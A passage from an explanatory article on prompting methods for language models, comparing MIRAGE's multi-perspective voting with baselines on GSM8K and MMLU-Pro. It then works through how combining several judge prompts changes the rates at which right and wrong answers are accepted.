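| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 64.4% | 75.8% | 77.2% | 1.61 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 80.6% | 80.2% | 84.4% | 1.45 |

Lagzian and colleagues write that MIRAGE outperforms all the baselines on this test, but Dipper did better with DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o. MIRAGE did use far fewer calls. Each figure comes from a single run on 500 problems, which gives a standard error of close to 2 points, so several of the differences are uncertain.

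The gains were larger on 400 science, mathematics and engineering questions from MMLU-Pro, where Gemini rose from 55.8% with a step-by-step prompt to 83.8%. Some of the baselines look weak. On GSM8K, the grade-school problems, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored only 85.5% with a step-by-step prompt and 96.2% with MIRAGE. MIRAGE used an average of 1.07 perspectives on these problems, so nearly every answer came from a single framed prompt and voting can't explain the gain. Either the first perspective was a much better framing or the step-by-step prompt had an avoidable fault, such as producing answers in a format that the grading program couldn't read.

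With Qwen2.5-7B on GSM8K, the best single perspective scored 74.1%, less than the 79.8% of an ordinary step-by-step prompt, but a vote over all 20 perspectives scored 88.4%. Voting can therefore beat an ordinary prompt even when every framing alone does worse. A vote over 20 plain step-by-step answers might have done as well, but Lagzian and colleagues didn't test this. They compared their vote with single prompts and with Dipper's three and five votes.

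### Several judge prompts for one answer

Open-ended tasks such as advice have no known answer and no majority answer to count, so a model has to judge the responses. In constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model compares two responses using a principle from a written list, and its choices become training data. The different principles are similar to different framings of a question, except that they are given to the model that judges the responses.

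A program can also have a judge assess the same answer under several prompts and combine the verdicts. Suppose a judge accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones under each of three prompts. The table shows the combined results if the judge's mistakes are independent across prompts, and if they are always the same.

| Rule | Independent mistakes: right and wrong answers accepted | Identical mistakes: right and wrong answers accepted |
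|---|---|---|
| One prompt | 90%, 30% | 90%, 30% |
| At least two of three accept | 97%, 22% | 90%, 30% |
| All three accept | 73%, 3% | 90%, 30% |

Real judges fall between the two columns. The experiment with 12 prompts for checking proofs shows that some of a judge's mistakes depend on the prompt.

The difference matters more in training than in a single decision. If half of a model's answers are right, wrong ones make up 25% of the answers that a single judge prompt accepts. Requiring all three prompts to accept reduces this to 4% if the mistakes are independent. Training on these verdicts makes the wrong answers that pass every prompt more common. Adding more principles can't correct an error that the judge makes under all of them, so people still need to check a sample of the answers that every prompt accepts.
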